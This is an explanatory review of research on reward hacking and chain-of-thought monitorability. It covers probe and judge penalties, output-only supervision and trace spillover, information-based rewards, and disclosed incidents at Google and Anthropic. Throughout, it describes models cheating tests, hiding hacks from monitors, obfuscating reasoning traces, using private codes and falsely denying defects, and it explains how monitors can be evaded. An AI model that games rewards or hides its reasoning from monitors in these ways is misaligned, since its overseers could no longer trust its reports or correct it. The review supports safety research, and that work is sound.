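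A probe may also become less reliable once it affects the reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw that let the model overwrite the function running the tests. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds. The model wrote no reasoning trace, so their results concern penalties on answers and activations, not on written reasoning.

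When the reward included a penalty from a probe, most runs still ended in hacking. The model first found hacks that the probe had never been able to detect. Later, its activations shifted so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. An ordinary penalty caused this shift, even though training had no direct access to the probe's workings. A probe used only for auditing avoids this pressure, provided researchers don't keep changing the training until the probe stops flagging hacks.

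### A quiet monitor and continued hacking

In Zhou and Tao's experiment, Llama 3.1 solved Python exercises with one visible test, and two hidden tests determined whether a solution was a hack. In the single reference run without a monitor, the model hacked in 98% of attempts. The six runs that penalized the model for settling on the final code early in the trace all ended with a median suspicion score of zero, although their hacking rates ranged from 9% to 94%.

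The researchers tried three detectors during training: a probe and two measures of this early commitment. Before training, all three could distinguish hacks from honest solutions in a fixed set of examples, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.78. These results did not predict which training runs would produce hacks.

The average score was above zero even when the median was not, but it could be just as misleading. With one detector, which checked the trace at a single early point, a developer who chose the model with the lowest average score would have chosen the one that hacked most often of the three. That model hacked 93% of the time and had an average score of 0.02, while the two that hacked 9% and 13% of the time had averages of roughly 0.13 and 0.15.

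The probe wasn't working during training, so the model didn't need to evade it. Its score was practically zero from the first recorded step, and all three runs that used it ended with hacking rates of 95% to 97%. The researchers had validated the probe on activations at the end of the submitted code. During training, they read it after an added question and answer about whether the model had responded truthfully, and there its score barely varied.

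Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their penalty made low scores easy to reach. It compared each attempt with others on the same problem and always favored settling on an answer later. They also used a very weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.0001). These choices probably made evasion more likely than it would be under other penalties, but they don't affect the main finding that runs with the same low score behaved very differently.

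### When a penalty reduces misconduct

Penalties sometimes reduce misconduct. In three of Zhou and Tao's six runs with penalties on early commitment, the final hacking rate was between 9% and 16%. In those runs, 70% to 79% of the solutions that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs that ended in widespread hacking. The models had therefore not simply become worse at passing the visible test. The improvement might not have lasted, because training ended after 120 steps and widespread hacking began only at step 96 in one of the other runs.

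Anwar and colleagues also had some success in mathematics when they replaced the Qwen monitor with Llama 3.1. The new monitor at first flagged 53.1% of honest attempts, but this fell to 13.4% after they rewrote its instructions. In two of the three runs, hacking then stayed low and the models gave correct answers about as often as models trained on the true reward. In the third, hacking rose to nearly all attempts and the monitor stopped detecting it.

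Fewer false alarms cannot fully explain the two good runs. The Qwen monitor had a false-positive rate of only 9.6% on the same examples, yet models learned to evade it. The monitor's new instructions also stated that the grader had a flaw involving negative answers, which may have made the monitor harder to evade. Developers usually don't have this advantage, because they would fix a flaw they knew about.

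Wong and colleagues tested more directly what makes a penalty effective. They built artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy reduced hacking as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A real monitor makes the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly, and training can favor the answers that cause them, whereas random errors have no pattern for a model to exploit.

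With the 90%-accurate artificial monitor, an attempt at a real solution earned more on average than a hack (about 1.25 points versus 0.8), even though the model solved only about 35% of the problems.

One real monitor was a language model that judged the submitted answers. When its penalty was applied, the share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. The judge was slightly less accurate on such answers, but the correlation was only −0.03, so explanations alone account for little of its failure. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped one model and hurt another.

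Wong and colleagues found that interventions giving the model more information about the monitor's verdicts suppressed hacking better, but models also evaded those interventions more often. If penalties are too weak or infrequent, hacking remains worthwhile. If they are large or frequent enough to dominate the reward, the model learns mainly to satisfy the monitor. This may have happened in Anwar and colleagues' programming experiment, where the monitor's verdict counted twice as much as the tests.

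Adding easier programming problems also reduced hacking, both with and without a monitor, as one would expect if honest work becomes more rewarding. Wong and colleagues then applied their findings to two other tasks, in which a model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis when answering medical questions, or by adding false details when writing biographies. Some of the improved monitors kept misconduct at about its level before training.

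Penalties therefore work only under fairly demanding conditions. Honest work has to earn more reward than the hacks the monitor misses, including any the model discovers later, and the monitor has to leave most honest work unpenalized. A stronger KL penalty can also help, as it did in Cundy and Gleave's experiments on lying.

Even a successful penalty can make a monitor less reliable. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs and used it to penalize the model. When they repeated those runs with the same random seeds, no run ended in hacking and the activations did not shift to evade the probe. The probe also suppressed hacking with seven new seeds, but in those runs the model's activations changed so that the probe's score for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had learned to evade the probe even though hacking was suppressed,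 so the probe might miss hacking that began later.

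## Experiments that reward only the final answer

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) shows that penalizing only a model's final answer can also change its reasoning trace. In the paper's experiments, models stopped mentioning cheating in the trace but continued to cheat. OpenAI had proposed this kind of penalty after its 2025 experiments, because penalizing the trace itself can teach a model to hide its hacks. Under the proposal, developers would still penalize bad answers, but the monitor behind the penalty would never read the reasoning.

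This is spillover, which Korbak and colleagues had listed among the threats to monitorability. They also described a less direct version, in which the people who rate answers can see the traces, and the traces may influence their ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings then passes on the raters' preferences about traces, even if it reads only answers.

### How a penalty on the answer reaches the trace

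Suppose a response earns a task reward T and loses a penalty P, and both depend only on the answer. A basic reinforcement learning update then has the form

change in parameters ∝ (T − P) × [∇ log p(trace) + ∇ log p(answer given trace)]

Each ∇ log p term is the direction that makes that piece of text more probable. When the brackets are multiplied out, the penalty multiplies both the answer term and the trace term. The effect on the answer term is intended, because the model should learn to write better answers. But because the penalty also multiplies the trace term, training discourages any trace that tends to come before a penalized answer.

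Drori and colleagues call the effect of the trace term "conditional spillover" because the answer is conditioned on the trace. Suppose the model in the working-days example always submits the three stored answers and so earns 1 point from the tests. It also writes a short explanation for the user, and a grader that reads only this explanation subtracts 1 point if the model admits the hack there. The numbers below are invented.

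| Trace | Share of attempts | Chance that the explanation admits the hack | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the stored answers | 80% | 70% | 0.3 |
| Doesn't mention them | 20% | 10% | 0.9 |

The average reward over all attempts is 0.42. Attempts with open traces average 0.12 below that and attempts with silent traces average 0.48 above it, so training makes silent traces more common even though the grader is never given the traces.

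The pressure exists only because explanations tend to repeat the trace's content. If the model learned to write a clean explanation after an open trace, both kinds of trace would earn a reward of 1 and the pressure would stop. In the ideal trained model described earlier, with a very small β, open traces would fall only from 80% to 57%, which is their share of the attempts that originally escaped the penalty. In a real run, they could fall much further if the model changes its traces before it learns to separate them from its explanations.

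The other mechanism, parametric spillover, comes from the answer term. The same parameters produce both the trace and the answer, so an update that makes "I stored the expected results" less likely in the answer's explanation may also make it less likely in the trace, unless the model has learned to treat the two parts differently. This could happen even if the trace had no influence on the answer.

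### From a banned phrase to a judge

The group first reported spillover in a research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025). They trained Qwen3-4B on a version of the Largest Island task, in which the model must find the size of the largest island on a grid and submit it by running a checking script. They had added a random number to the expected answer, so the model could succeed only by reading the answer in the script or altering the script.

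In one set of runs, the model lost reward for writing "ground truth", the name of the variable that held the answer, in its final output. The phrase almost disappeared from its traces as well, with no loss in task performance. This result is weak evidence of obfuscation on its own. The model often just used other words, and in one trace it wrote that the verifier was expecting the answer 22, which any competent monitor would understand. Tomek Korbak, commenting on the research note, suggested that training might have made the phrase less likely everywhere, which would not work for more complicated kinds of concealment.

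A second set of runs replaced the banned phrase with a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which assessed whether the model's explanations revealed that it was reading the script. The judge had no access to the trace or the commands the model ran. Early in training, the model wrote in its traces that the script gave the answer as 7. Later, it worked through the grid again without mentioning the script. In some turns, the model read the code but claimed in its explanation that it couldn't see it.

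Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the result came with many caveats. The hack needed little or no reasoning, there was only one task, and cheating was the only way to earn the task reward. The reward was also close to a penalty on the trace, since the researchers had removed the command from what the judge saw. With the penalty, the judge's score for revealing the hack, when applied to the traces, was about 0.13, compared with 0.32 without it, and the success rate was 11 percentage points lower. Shah suggested that one could read this as evidence that rewards that encourage obfuscation make models less competitive.

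Luke Marks accepted the caveats but replied that a run four times as long had lowered the score to 0.05. Its success rate was 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% for the shorter runs. This was only one run, but it suggests that the loss of performance was at least partly temporary. Marks also said that the team had not needed to search for a setup that worked. The two banned phrases were the first it tried, although the judge's instructions took a few attempts.

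### Results on three tasks

Drori and colleagues then tested three tasks, two of them with larger models, and averaged 10 runs for each condition. In every task they also ran the answer's penalty check on the trace, but only to measure it.

In the terminal task, Qwen3-8B again had to submit an answer through a checking script, and it could reliably find the answer only by reading the script. One version penalized the word "verifier" in the output, and another had a judge look for any mention of reading the script's code. In the hint task, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers the researchers had chosen at random. A hint gave the answer away, for example by attributing it to a professor, and a judge penalized the model for mentioning the hint.

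In both tasks, the penalty on the output reduced what the traces revealed. With the judge in the terminal task, 17% of traces mentioned reading the code when there was no penalty, compared with 6% when there was one. The relative drop is large, but a monitor would have missed most of the cheating even without the penalty.

In the remaining task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and it lost reward for writing out the fully expanded derivative in its output. The model stopped writing the expansion in its traces too, but kept solving the problems. Drori and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't obfuscation, because the penalized behavior was writing the expansion and the model had really stopped doing it. The result does show that a rule about the answer can change how a model reasons. A developer who asks for concise answers might similarly remove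 intermediate steps that a monitor relies on.

In these results, the models left out things they didn't need to write, or described a method they hadn't used. None of the results involved hidden codes. They are therefore compatible with Emmons and colleagues' argument that misconduct is harder to hide when it requires written reasoning.

### Separating the trace from the answer

To prevent parametric spillover, Drori and colleagues used two models, one to write the trace and the other to read it and write the answer. They call this method "mind and face", and it follows an earlier proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. To prevent conditional spillover, they used a method they call "reward targeting". It bases the part of the update for the trace on the task reward alone, and the part for the answer on both the task reward and the penalty.

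Each method blocks only one of the two routes. With two models, the model that writes the trace still gets a higher reward when its text leads to an acceptable answer. This may be why using separate models had restored the banned phrase "ground truth" in only 5 of the 10 runs in the research note.

The table compares training with the penalty alone to training with the penalty and both remedies. "Detected" is the share of traces that contained the penalized content, so a higher share is better for a monitor. The reward is the task reward minus the output penalty. Some figures are approximate.

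| Task and penalty | Detected, penalty alone | Detected, both remedies | Reward, penalty alone | Reward, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, banned word | 0% | 85% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Terminal, judge | 6% | 21% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Polynomials, banned expansion | Near 0% | 26% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hints, judge | Low | Close to the level without a penalty | High | Near 0 |

The paper's abstract describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement over regular training, meaning that they improved monitorability or task performance without reducing the other. That fits the terminal and polynomial tasks but not the hint task, where combining the remedies kept the traces informative but eliminated almost all the reward. Each remedy alone also kept hints visible in the trace, with a smaller loss of reward. The near-zero total reward under the combined remedies could mean that the model stopped using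 the hints, or that it used them and kept being penalized for saying so.

Another obstacle is that the developer has to keep two models in memory, and the one that writes the answer must first process the whole trace. In the group's early experiments, runs with two models of equal size took about 30% longer. Using a smaller model for the answer might reduce this, since writing the answer is the easier task. Reward targeting needs no second model, but the developer must separate the reward for solving the task from the reward for how the answer looks, and a single preference score for the whole answer mixes the two.

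### Whether concealment carries over to new tasks

A model that learned to keep quiet about one script might still be open about everything else. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), whom Zhou and Tao cite for evidence that obfuscation learned from answer-only supervision generalizes across tasks, tested this on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question came with extra information that the model's instructions said to ignore, but the reward favored using it:

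- leaked grader scores that pointed to a wrong answer on a knowledge question
- a user's stated belief, where agreeing earned the reward
- a leaked and incomplete set of tests that an incorrect function passed
- a benefit to the user from choosing the morally corrupt option

The researchers trained each model on three of these sets, mixed with 800 ordinary questions, and tested it on the fourth and on medical questions in which the user held a false and dangerous belief. A language model penalized any admission of the hack, either in the trace or only in the short summary that followed it.

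When the penalty applied only to the summary, models used the forbidden information on the unfamiliar tasks, including the medical ones, and their traces increasingly left it out. In one medical example, the model feigned uncertainty about basic first aid for burns in its trace, then chose the essential oils that the user favored. In other traces, the model commented on the wording of the question instead, or reasoned normally and reached the rewarded answer without mentioning why. A monitor that looks for only one of these patterns would miss the others.

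The strength of the effect is harder to determine. The researchers trained with four random seeds but published the curves that showed the effect most clearly, so the curves show what can happen but not how typical it is. The grader was also stricter with summaries than with traces, so comparing the two conditions can't show whether spillover is weaker than direct pressure.

The extra information always appeared between the same pair of tags during training, so a model might have learned only to avoid discussing tagged text. To check, the researchers rewrote the test questions with the information in ordinary prose. For 8-billion-parameter models penalized on the trace, obfuscation still appeared when the unfamiliar task involved the leaked scores or the code. It did not generalize to the task involving the user's beliefs, and the results for the morally corrupt options were unclear. The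 models apparently learned something broader than a rule about tags, but not a general habit of concealment.

All the tasks were multiple choice, and none required written reasoning to exploit the extra information. The researchers did not test other model families, frontier models or the kind of preference training that developers apply to released products. They also did not test whether separate models or reward targeting would stop the habit from spreading.

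### Traces that argue for the answer

Rewarding only the final answer can change the reasoning trace, even when training doesn't penalize how the answer or the trace looks. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model either to comply with harmful requests or to always prefer one kind of option, such as the safer of two bets. They gave it written principles that demanded the opposite. As training progressed, the model violated the principles more often and increasingly distorted them in its traces to justify its answers. In one trace, it justified writing a racist essay by claiming that the essay would anger people and so raise awareness of racism.

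These traces made a small monitor, the original Llama model, worse at recognizing violations. The researchers counted the cases in which it recognized a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the trace. This number grew over training in all five settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable monitor, was misled in at most 2 of about 60 cases, with no upward trend.

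Part of the effect may come from the prompt. In four of the settings, the prompt told the model to state which response it thought was correct before going through the principles, which encourages it to justify that choice afterward. With a plainer instruction to follow the principles, this kind of reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning and distinguish it from unfaithfulness, since a trace could accurately record a biased line of thought. Unlike the traces in the terminal task, these include discussion of the principles that the answer violates. A search for admissions of wrongdoing would find little, so a monitor needs to judge whether the argument is sound.

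### What is left of the rule against training on traces

"Never train on the trace" is still a useful rule, because a grader that reads the trace gives the model an incentive to reason less openly, however clean its answer is. If the grader reads only the answer, the model can reason openly and write a clean answer without losing reward. The experiments show that small models often fail to settle on this combination. Korbak expects less spillover in larger models and in those with more reasoning training, which may separate the trace from the answer more sharply. Spillover might sometimes help a monitor. Schoen suggests, for example, that rewarding readable answers made Claude's traces more readable.

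Much also depends on what the answer's grader penalizes. In the terminal and hint tasks and in Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' experiments, the model earned reward for cheating and lost reward for admitting it. A grader that examined the submitted code or the commands could penalize the cheating itself, so the model would have less to hide. Developers can't always do this, because graders of ordinary answers often have only the model's own account of what it did.

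Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* considers a case in which OpenAI's graders accidentally saw a small proportion of traces. It says spillover from training on outputs very plausibly affects monitorability more than that accident did, and warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on keeping traces out of training. No published experiment has compared the two effects in a frontier model, so the comparison is a judgment.

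A developer can follow the rule fully and still not know whether its traces have changed. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers publish results from several faithfulness tests run before and after post-training. Comparing these results could reveal a decline caused by spillover even if no grader had read a trace, although it couldn't separate spillover from the other effects of training. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic and OpenAI report some faithfulness tests, but no leading developer reports a comprehensive set. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose adding a training stage that makes traces more informative, in addition to protecting them from direct pressure.

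## Experiments that train traces to stay informative

Developers sometimes train traces to be more useful to readers. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward was an early example, though it concerned only the form of the trace. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier work was inconsistent on whether training pressure does harm. Kaufmann and colleagues' framework predicts that a trace reward helps when it is aligned with the output reward. Anwar and colleagues tried to build such a reward without deciding in advance which misconduct to look for. They rewarded traces that make the answer easier to predict.

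### How much a trace reveals about the answer

The quantity behind this reward is the mutual information between the trace and the answer, given the question:

I(Z; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | Z, X)

Here X is the question, Z the trace and Y the answer. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who has read only the question, and H(Y | Z, X) is what remains once they have also read the trace. Mutual information is therefore the uncertainty that the trace removes, on average. (Anwar and colleagues write O for the answer and use Y for the property a monitor looks for.)

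Suppose the model in the working-days example submits either a proper function or the three stored answers, each half the time. Before anyone reads the trace, the uncertainty about which one it submitted is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss.

| What an ideal reader learns from the trace | Remaining uncertainty | Mutual information | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
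| One answer is 70% likely | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits | 70% |
| One answer is 90% likely | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| Which answer will follow | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |

The 0.47 bits in the third row equal −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1. Anwar and colleagues prove that, for an evenly balanced yes-or-no property, no monitor can reach these accuracies with less information. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% takes another 0.39 bits, almost as much as raising it from 70% to 90%.

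An honest trace can have no mutual information with the answer. If the model always submits the stored answers, a reader who knows this is already certain what it will submit, so the trace adds no information even when the model openly discloses what it is doing.

Some mutual information is necessary for a trace to help a monitor. Let C be the property of interest, such as whether the code cheats, and assume it depends only on the question and the answer. Then

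I(Z; Y | X) = I(Z; C | X) + I(Z; Y | C, X)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so a trace that carries no information about the answer also carries none about cheating. Reading such a trace cannot help someone judge whether the model cheated any better than guessing from the question alone.

High mutual information is not enough, because all of it may be in the second term. A trace could reveal how the code will name its variables but not whether it stores the test answers. The monitor also has to interpret the trace correctly. For example, a model might write about calendars whenever it is about to submit the stored answers, and about stored answers whenever it is about to submit a proper function. The mutual information would be the full 1 bit, but a monitor that reads the traces literally would be wrong every time. *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability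 and Methods for Improving It* therefore states that the trace must contain enough information about the property and that the monitor must be able to extract it.

### Rewarding informative traces during training

Anwar and colleagues estimate mutual information from the group of attempts that group relative policy optimization already generates for each question. The score for attempt i is

Î_i = log p(y_i | x, z_i) − log [ (1/n) Σ_k p(y_i | x, z_k) ]

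The first term measures the probability the model assigns to an answer after the trace that led to it. The second uses the answer's average probability across the n traces in the group. If a hack has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.5 on average across the group, the score is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If the hack is equally probable after every trace, the score is zero. The researchers divide the score by the answer's length, rescale it and cap it.

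They added this information reward to the runs in which the task and monitor rewards together had taught Qwen models to hide their hacks.

| Task | Reward | Attempts that hacked | Correct solutions | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Task + monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| Programming | Task + monitor + information | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
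| Mathematics | Task + monitor | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Mathematics | Task + monitor + information | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Lean | Task + monitor | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Lean | Task + monitor + information | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% | 74.2% |

Hacking fell sharply in all three tasks, and the share of correct solutions came within 5 to 11 percentage points of that of models trained on the true reward. Monitor accuracy also rose, but the models now hacked so little that a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been about as accurate in programming and more accurate in the other two tasks. In Lean, the monitor was wrong about 49% of attempts although only 26% were hacks, so at least 23% of attempts were false alarms. These results show that the reward prevented most hacking, but not that the monitor would catch the remaining hacks.

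The reward sizes help explain the programming result. The information reward was worth up to 0.5 points, far more than the roughly 0.12 points that an undetected hack gained over honest work. A hack left out of the trace earns little of the information reward, and a hack described in the trace loses the monitor reward, so honest work with an informative trace earns the most.

The information reward was less reliable in the equation task, where the model earned extra reward if the monitor predicted a wrong answer. In one of five runs, the 3-billion-parameter model stopped trying to fool the monitor. In three, it wrote out more steps but sometimes included mistakes that didn't carry over into its answers. In the fifth, it wrote text that the monitor couldn't follow. That run did badly on the equations but had by far the highest estimated mutual information.

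The fifth run exposes a weakness in the reward. The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so a private code counts as informative if the model itself can read it. Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, but did not test this.

### Repairing damaged traces

*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses the information reward for a separate training stage, which a developer can apply after other training has made traces less informative. This stage uses no task reward, monitor verdicts or labels for good or bad behavior.

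The training concentrates on the least informative traces. It caps scores at the 75th percentile of each group, so the model gains nothing by making its most informative traces even more informative.

It also limits how much training can change the answers that follow a given trace. The limit uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

average of [p_new(y | x, z) / p_old(y | x, z) − 1]² ≤ ε

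The average is over answers from the model before this stage, and ε is the budget for change. If a trace used to lead to stored answers 50% of the time and now does so 60% of the time, the divergence in the two-answer example is 0.04. If training reverses the meaning of a trace, so that stored answers follow it 10% of the time instead of 90%, the divergence is about 7.1. A budget of 0.4 or 1, as in the experiments, therefore makes it hard to give existing traces new private meanings.

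The model can still change which traces it writes. It might keep hacking but admit it, which the paper calls revelation, or switch to honest reasoning followed by honest code, which it calls replacement.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of damaged model. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, after training that rewarded shorter traces. On graduate-level science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as measured by legibility and coverage, and kept 80% of the reduction in trace length. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability. Simply rewarding longer traces worked about as well for this model.

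Another was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to hide its reasoning even though no reward had been applied to its traces. The researchers had fine-tuned it on invented texts about a company whose support assistant hides product defects, then on texts about a monitor that looks for such concealment. The repair reduced false denials of known defects from 55.6% to 24.5% of responses and raised the monitor's recall on such denials from 39.5% to 93.1%. These are averages of only two runs, which differed considerably in how often the model still lied. The researchers failed to create the same behavior in two other models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

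The remaining model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, had learned to evade a monitor on the programming task. The table compares the model before further training with the model after each of three kinds of further training. A true pass is a solution that passes all three tests.

| | Before | Reward for longer traces | Information reward without the limit | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that hacked | 86.3% | 64.4% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
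| True passes | 11.2% | 26.5% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Monitor's recall | 1.4% | 3.9% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False-positive rate | 2.9% | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

Longer traces alone cannot explain the improvement, because the model rewarded for length wrote traces about as long as those from the full method. Removing the limit on divergence raised recall, but it also made false alarms five times as common, and the model solved far fewer problems.

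Most of the gain came from replacing the original model's traces. When the researchers had the original model write code from the repaired models' traces, it solved 47.6% of problems, compared with 12.0% from its own traces. The repaired models solved 48.2% from the same traces. The original model could already turn an honest trace into correct code, but it rarely wrote an honest trace itself.

### What the monitor still misses

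With a recall of 37.4%, the monitor still missed more than 60% of hacks. It missed about 85 hacks per 100 attempts before the repair and about 17 afterwards. Most of this drop came from less frequent hacking, since at the earlier recall of 1.4% the monitor would have missed only about 26 hacks per 100 attempts after the repair. Even then, roughly one in five unflagged attempts was a hack, so the absence of a flag was weak evidence of honest work.

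No monitor could detect some of the missed hacks from the trace alone. In one problem, the model had to find the smallest number in a list. Its trace described using Python's built-in function for this, but its code recognized the two visible test lists and returned their answers. The monitor missed all six hacks that the repaired models wrote for this problem.

In a further sample of 144 hacks by repaired models, a language model judged whether each trace matched the code. The monitor caught 65 of the 88 hacks with matching traces and 6 of the 56 with traces that didn't match. About a third of the hacks it missed had matching traces, and a better monitor might catch those, but catching the rest would require access to the code.

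### Whether models can game the information reward

*Monitorability Is Trainable* addresses the concern that a model can learn to satisfy any reward on its trace without becoming more open. It argues that training gives the model no particular monitor to evade, because the reward uses no monitor or label. The paper accepts that a training objective cannot guarantee this protection.

The reply addresses only one way of gaming the reward. Removing the monitor from training does not by itself keep traces honest, as the earlier mathematics and Lean runs showed. A model could also earn the information reward by using a private code, as in the equation task, or by copying its answer into the trace. The limit on divergence should discourage private codes, but researchers have not tried the full method on a task that rewards using one.

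Copying has been a minor problem so far. About 35% of the repaired programming models' traces contained copied code, but deleting it lowered recall only from 37.4% to 35.6%. In a stress test of the earlier reward, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator favored reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces containing the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. The researchers saw no meaningful difference in mutual information, although their estimate was 26% higher than with the standard prompt. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of traces.

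The method might also teach a model to control its trace, which would help it hide its reasoning when it had an incentive to. To check this, the researchers gave the compressed model instructions about how to write its trace. After adjusting for length, it followed them 6.1% of the time before the repair and 6.0% or 7.0% afterwards, depending on how much change was allowed.

Researchers could run a stronger test by resuming ordinary training after the repair, with a flawed task reward and a penalty from a monitor, and measuring whether recall declines. They could then check the traces using monitors and kinds of misconduct that were not used to develop the method. Anwar and colleagues say that continued training and adaptive attempts at evasion still need study.

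Such a test would be most useful on larger models. The February experiments mainly trained models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The later paper's models had up to 120 billion, but the only one trained to evade a monitor had 7 billion and worked on short Python exercises. Calculating the reward would also take more compute on longer tasks with many actions, because the researchers would have to generate and score many alternative continuations.

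## Incidents in which frontier training touched the trace

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each disclosed cases in which a training reward accidentally depended on what a model wrote in its reasoning trace. Nobody designed these cases to produce obfuscation, so they show what can go wrong in ordinary development. But the companies usually noticed the error too late to set up a proper comparison.

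### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the clearest case, a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacks, to the model's written reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google later used the run to estimate the effect of training on traces, and reported three figures that measure different things.

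| What Google measured | Change over the run | What the figure is relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Features of solutions that are associated with reward hacking | Up 26% | Their level at the start |
| Hacking-related terms | Down 61% | Their frequency at the start |
| Hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% | All reward hacks at that point |

The 61% drop is in the use of certain terms, not in the number of hacks the model discussed. If there were 1,000 hacks at the start and they increased by 26%, in line with the features associated with them, silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Use of the terms may have fallen faster because the model mentioned each hack more briefly, or in words that Google's count didn't include.

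A developer who tracked only the terms would have concluded that hacking was becoming much rarer, when it had probably become more common. Reading the traces would have worked better, since the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks at the end of the run. The traces remained more informative than in Anwar and colleagues' programming runs, where the monitor missed most hacks. However, a longer run or a stronger penalty might have led the model to mention fewer of its hacks.

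Google also looked at a comparable run from after it had removed the traces from view, and in that run the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, and few other incidents offer such a comparison. But the two runs may have differed in other ways, and Zhou and Tao's experiments showed how much runs can differ even when only the random seed changes.

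The comparison doesn't establish that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because models often find more hacks as training continues. A small run also can't show how large the effect would be in a production model such as Gemini 4 Argon.

### Anthropic's exposed traces

Anthropic's disclosures concern models it released. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the traces went to a preference model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

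Anthropic said at the time that it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. It thought the error could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

By August, Anthropic had found more leaks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's new estimates of the share of episodes that exposed the trace and were used in training.

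| Claude model | Estimated share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, possibly because the August figures count only episodes that Anthropic trained on. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is far below the 8% that Redwood Research had given for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. All the August figures may be too low, since Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were fixed. According to a news report on Webull, the 2.7% is a lower bound, and new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

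Anthropic's view of the effect also changed. According to thezvi, the August report concludes that the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, citing the model's results on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic saw no evidence that the traces had become less faithful. Both findings could be true if the traces were accurate about the main task but left out more of what a monitor needed.

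It is hard to tell from comparing released models whether the leak caused such a result. Mythos Preview had the largest known exposure, but it was also more capable than earlier Claude models, and a more capable model may be able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

In an earlier test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did as well as before. This suggests the model wasn't using a private code, since a paraphrase should have destroyed the code and lowered its scores. But the test provides little evidence about omissions, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original trace left out.

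The share of exposed episodes is only a rough measure of the harm. Redwood Research describes a separate error in Opus 4.6 that exposed less than 0.01% of samples. Those samples came mostly near the end of training, so they could plausibly still have influenced the finished model and any successors trained on its traces.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training. He suspects that spillover from rewards on the answer contributed more than accidental exposure of the trace. In his view, Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between the trace and the answer, and sometimes does its thinking in the answer, where rewards apply directly.

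### Traces seen by OpenAI's graders

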